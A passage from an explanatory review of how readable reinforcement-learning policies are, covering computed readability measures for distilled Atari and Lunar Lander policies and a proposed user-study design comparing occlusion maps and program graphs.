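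Kohler and colleagues estimate readability by computer. The time a policy takes to calculate one action is a stand-in for the effort of working it out by hand, and the policy's size in bytes is a stand-in for the effort of reading it all. Before measuring, they "unfold" every policy into plain Python that performs one operation after another. Without this step, policies of the same type but very different sizes take almost the same time to run, because the software carries out many operations at once.

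They then distilled expert networks into about 40,000 small policies: linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and small neural networks. The two measures of readability, running time and size, can rank these policies differently. A balanced tree with 64 endpoints contains 63 questions, but choosing an action requires answering only six of them, whereas a network uses all its weights every time. Trees were more readable than networks by running time, but networks were sometimes more readable by size.

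More readable policies did not always perform worse. In Lunar Lander, policies could be made more readable up to a point without reducing the reward, and a small network was the best compromise between readability and reward. In Pong, the best compromise was a tree, and only policies above a minimum level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that keeping a policy simple can help it generalize, but none of the small policies solved Seaquest.

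The Atari policies received lists of objects, not images, with 20 numbers for Pong and 180 for Seaquest. The number of inputs was by far the best predictor of how long a good policy took to run, so these results may not carry over to policies that take 28,224 pixel values as input.

The measures could also be misleading for a program graph. Unfolding the Freeway program would turn each dilation of the image into thousands of separate operations, although someone who knows image processing can understand "dilate" as a single step. A descriptive variable name adds bytes, so it would worsen the program's score on the size measure. Kohler and colleagues support their measures by comparing them with user studies of classifiers, in which people found trees easier to understand than formulas. Participants in those studies didn't have to predict what an agent would do next.

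### A trial for program graphs

None of the user studies described here tested people reading the program graph of an agent that acts from images. The closest study is in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where participants answered 20 questions about a miniature Pac-Man game. Half the questions came with explanations based on VIPER, the tree-copying method, and half with the paper's own explanations, which mark strategically important states. Participants rated the paper's explanations more highly. The readers in the Freeway comparison of maps and graphs were experts who had helped to build the system.

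A trial could settle the question by using the same evolved agents for every explanation. All participants would watch the same clips, one group with no explanation and the others with occlusion maps, the program graph, or both. The maps should cover all the frames that the program reads, and the graph should show its node values on a few example frames. The researchers should spread programmers and non-programmers evenly across the groups and report results for each separately.

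The first task would be to predict the agent's next action. If the Freeway chicken moves up on most frames, someone who always answers "up" will score well, so the test needs plenty of frames where it does something else. It should also include altered games, for example with the middle-lane car moved, so that people have to understand the agent's rule rather than remember the clips.

The second task would use two Pong programs with similar scores, one that follows the ball and one that copies the height of the opponent's paddle. Participants would decide which program will fail when the opponent freezes. A graph shows which two heights the program compares. A map might also reveal the difference, but only if it clearly separates the ball from the paddle.

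Readers might get most of their understanding from a label such as `car_in_the_middle` rather than from the graph, so the study needs a separate control for names. Some readers should get the graph with only its function names, and others should get it with labels written by an expert. Including one wrong label would test whether people check what a node computes or just trust its name. The researchers should ask about satisfaction separately and not count it as evidence of understanding.

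If half of the people who see only clips choose the right Pong program, and the graph raises this to 65%, the trial would need roughly 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes one question per person, and asking each person about several pairs of programs would reduce the number needed. Huber and colleagues had about 33 people in each group, so their study could have missed a modest benefit from maps.
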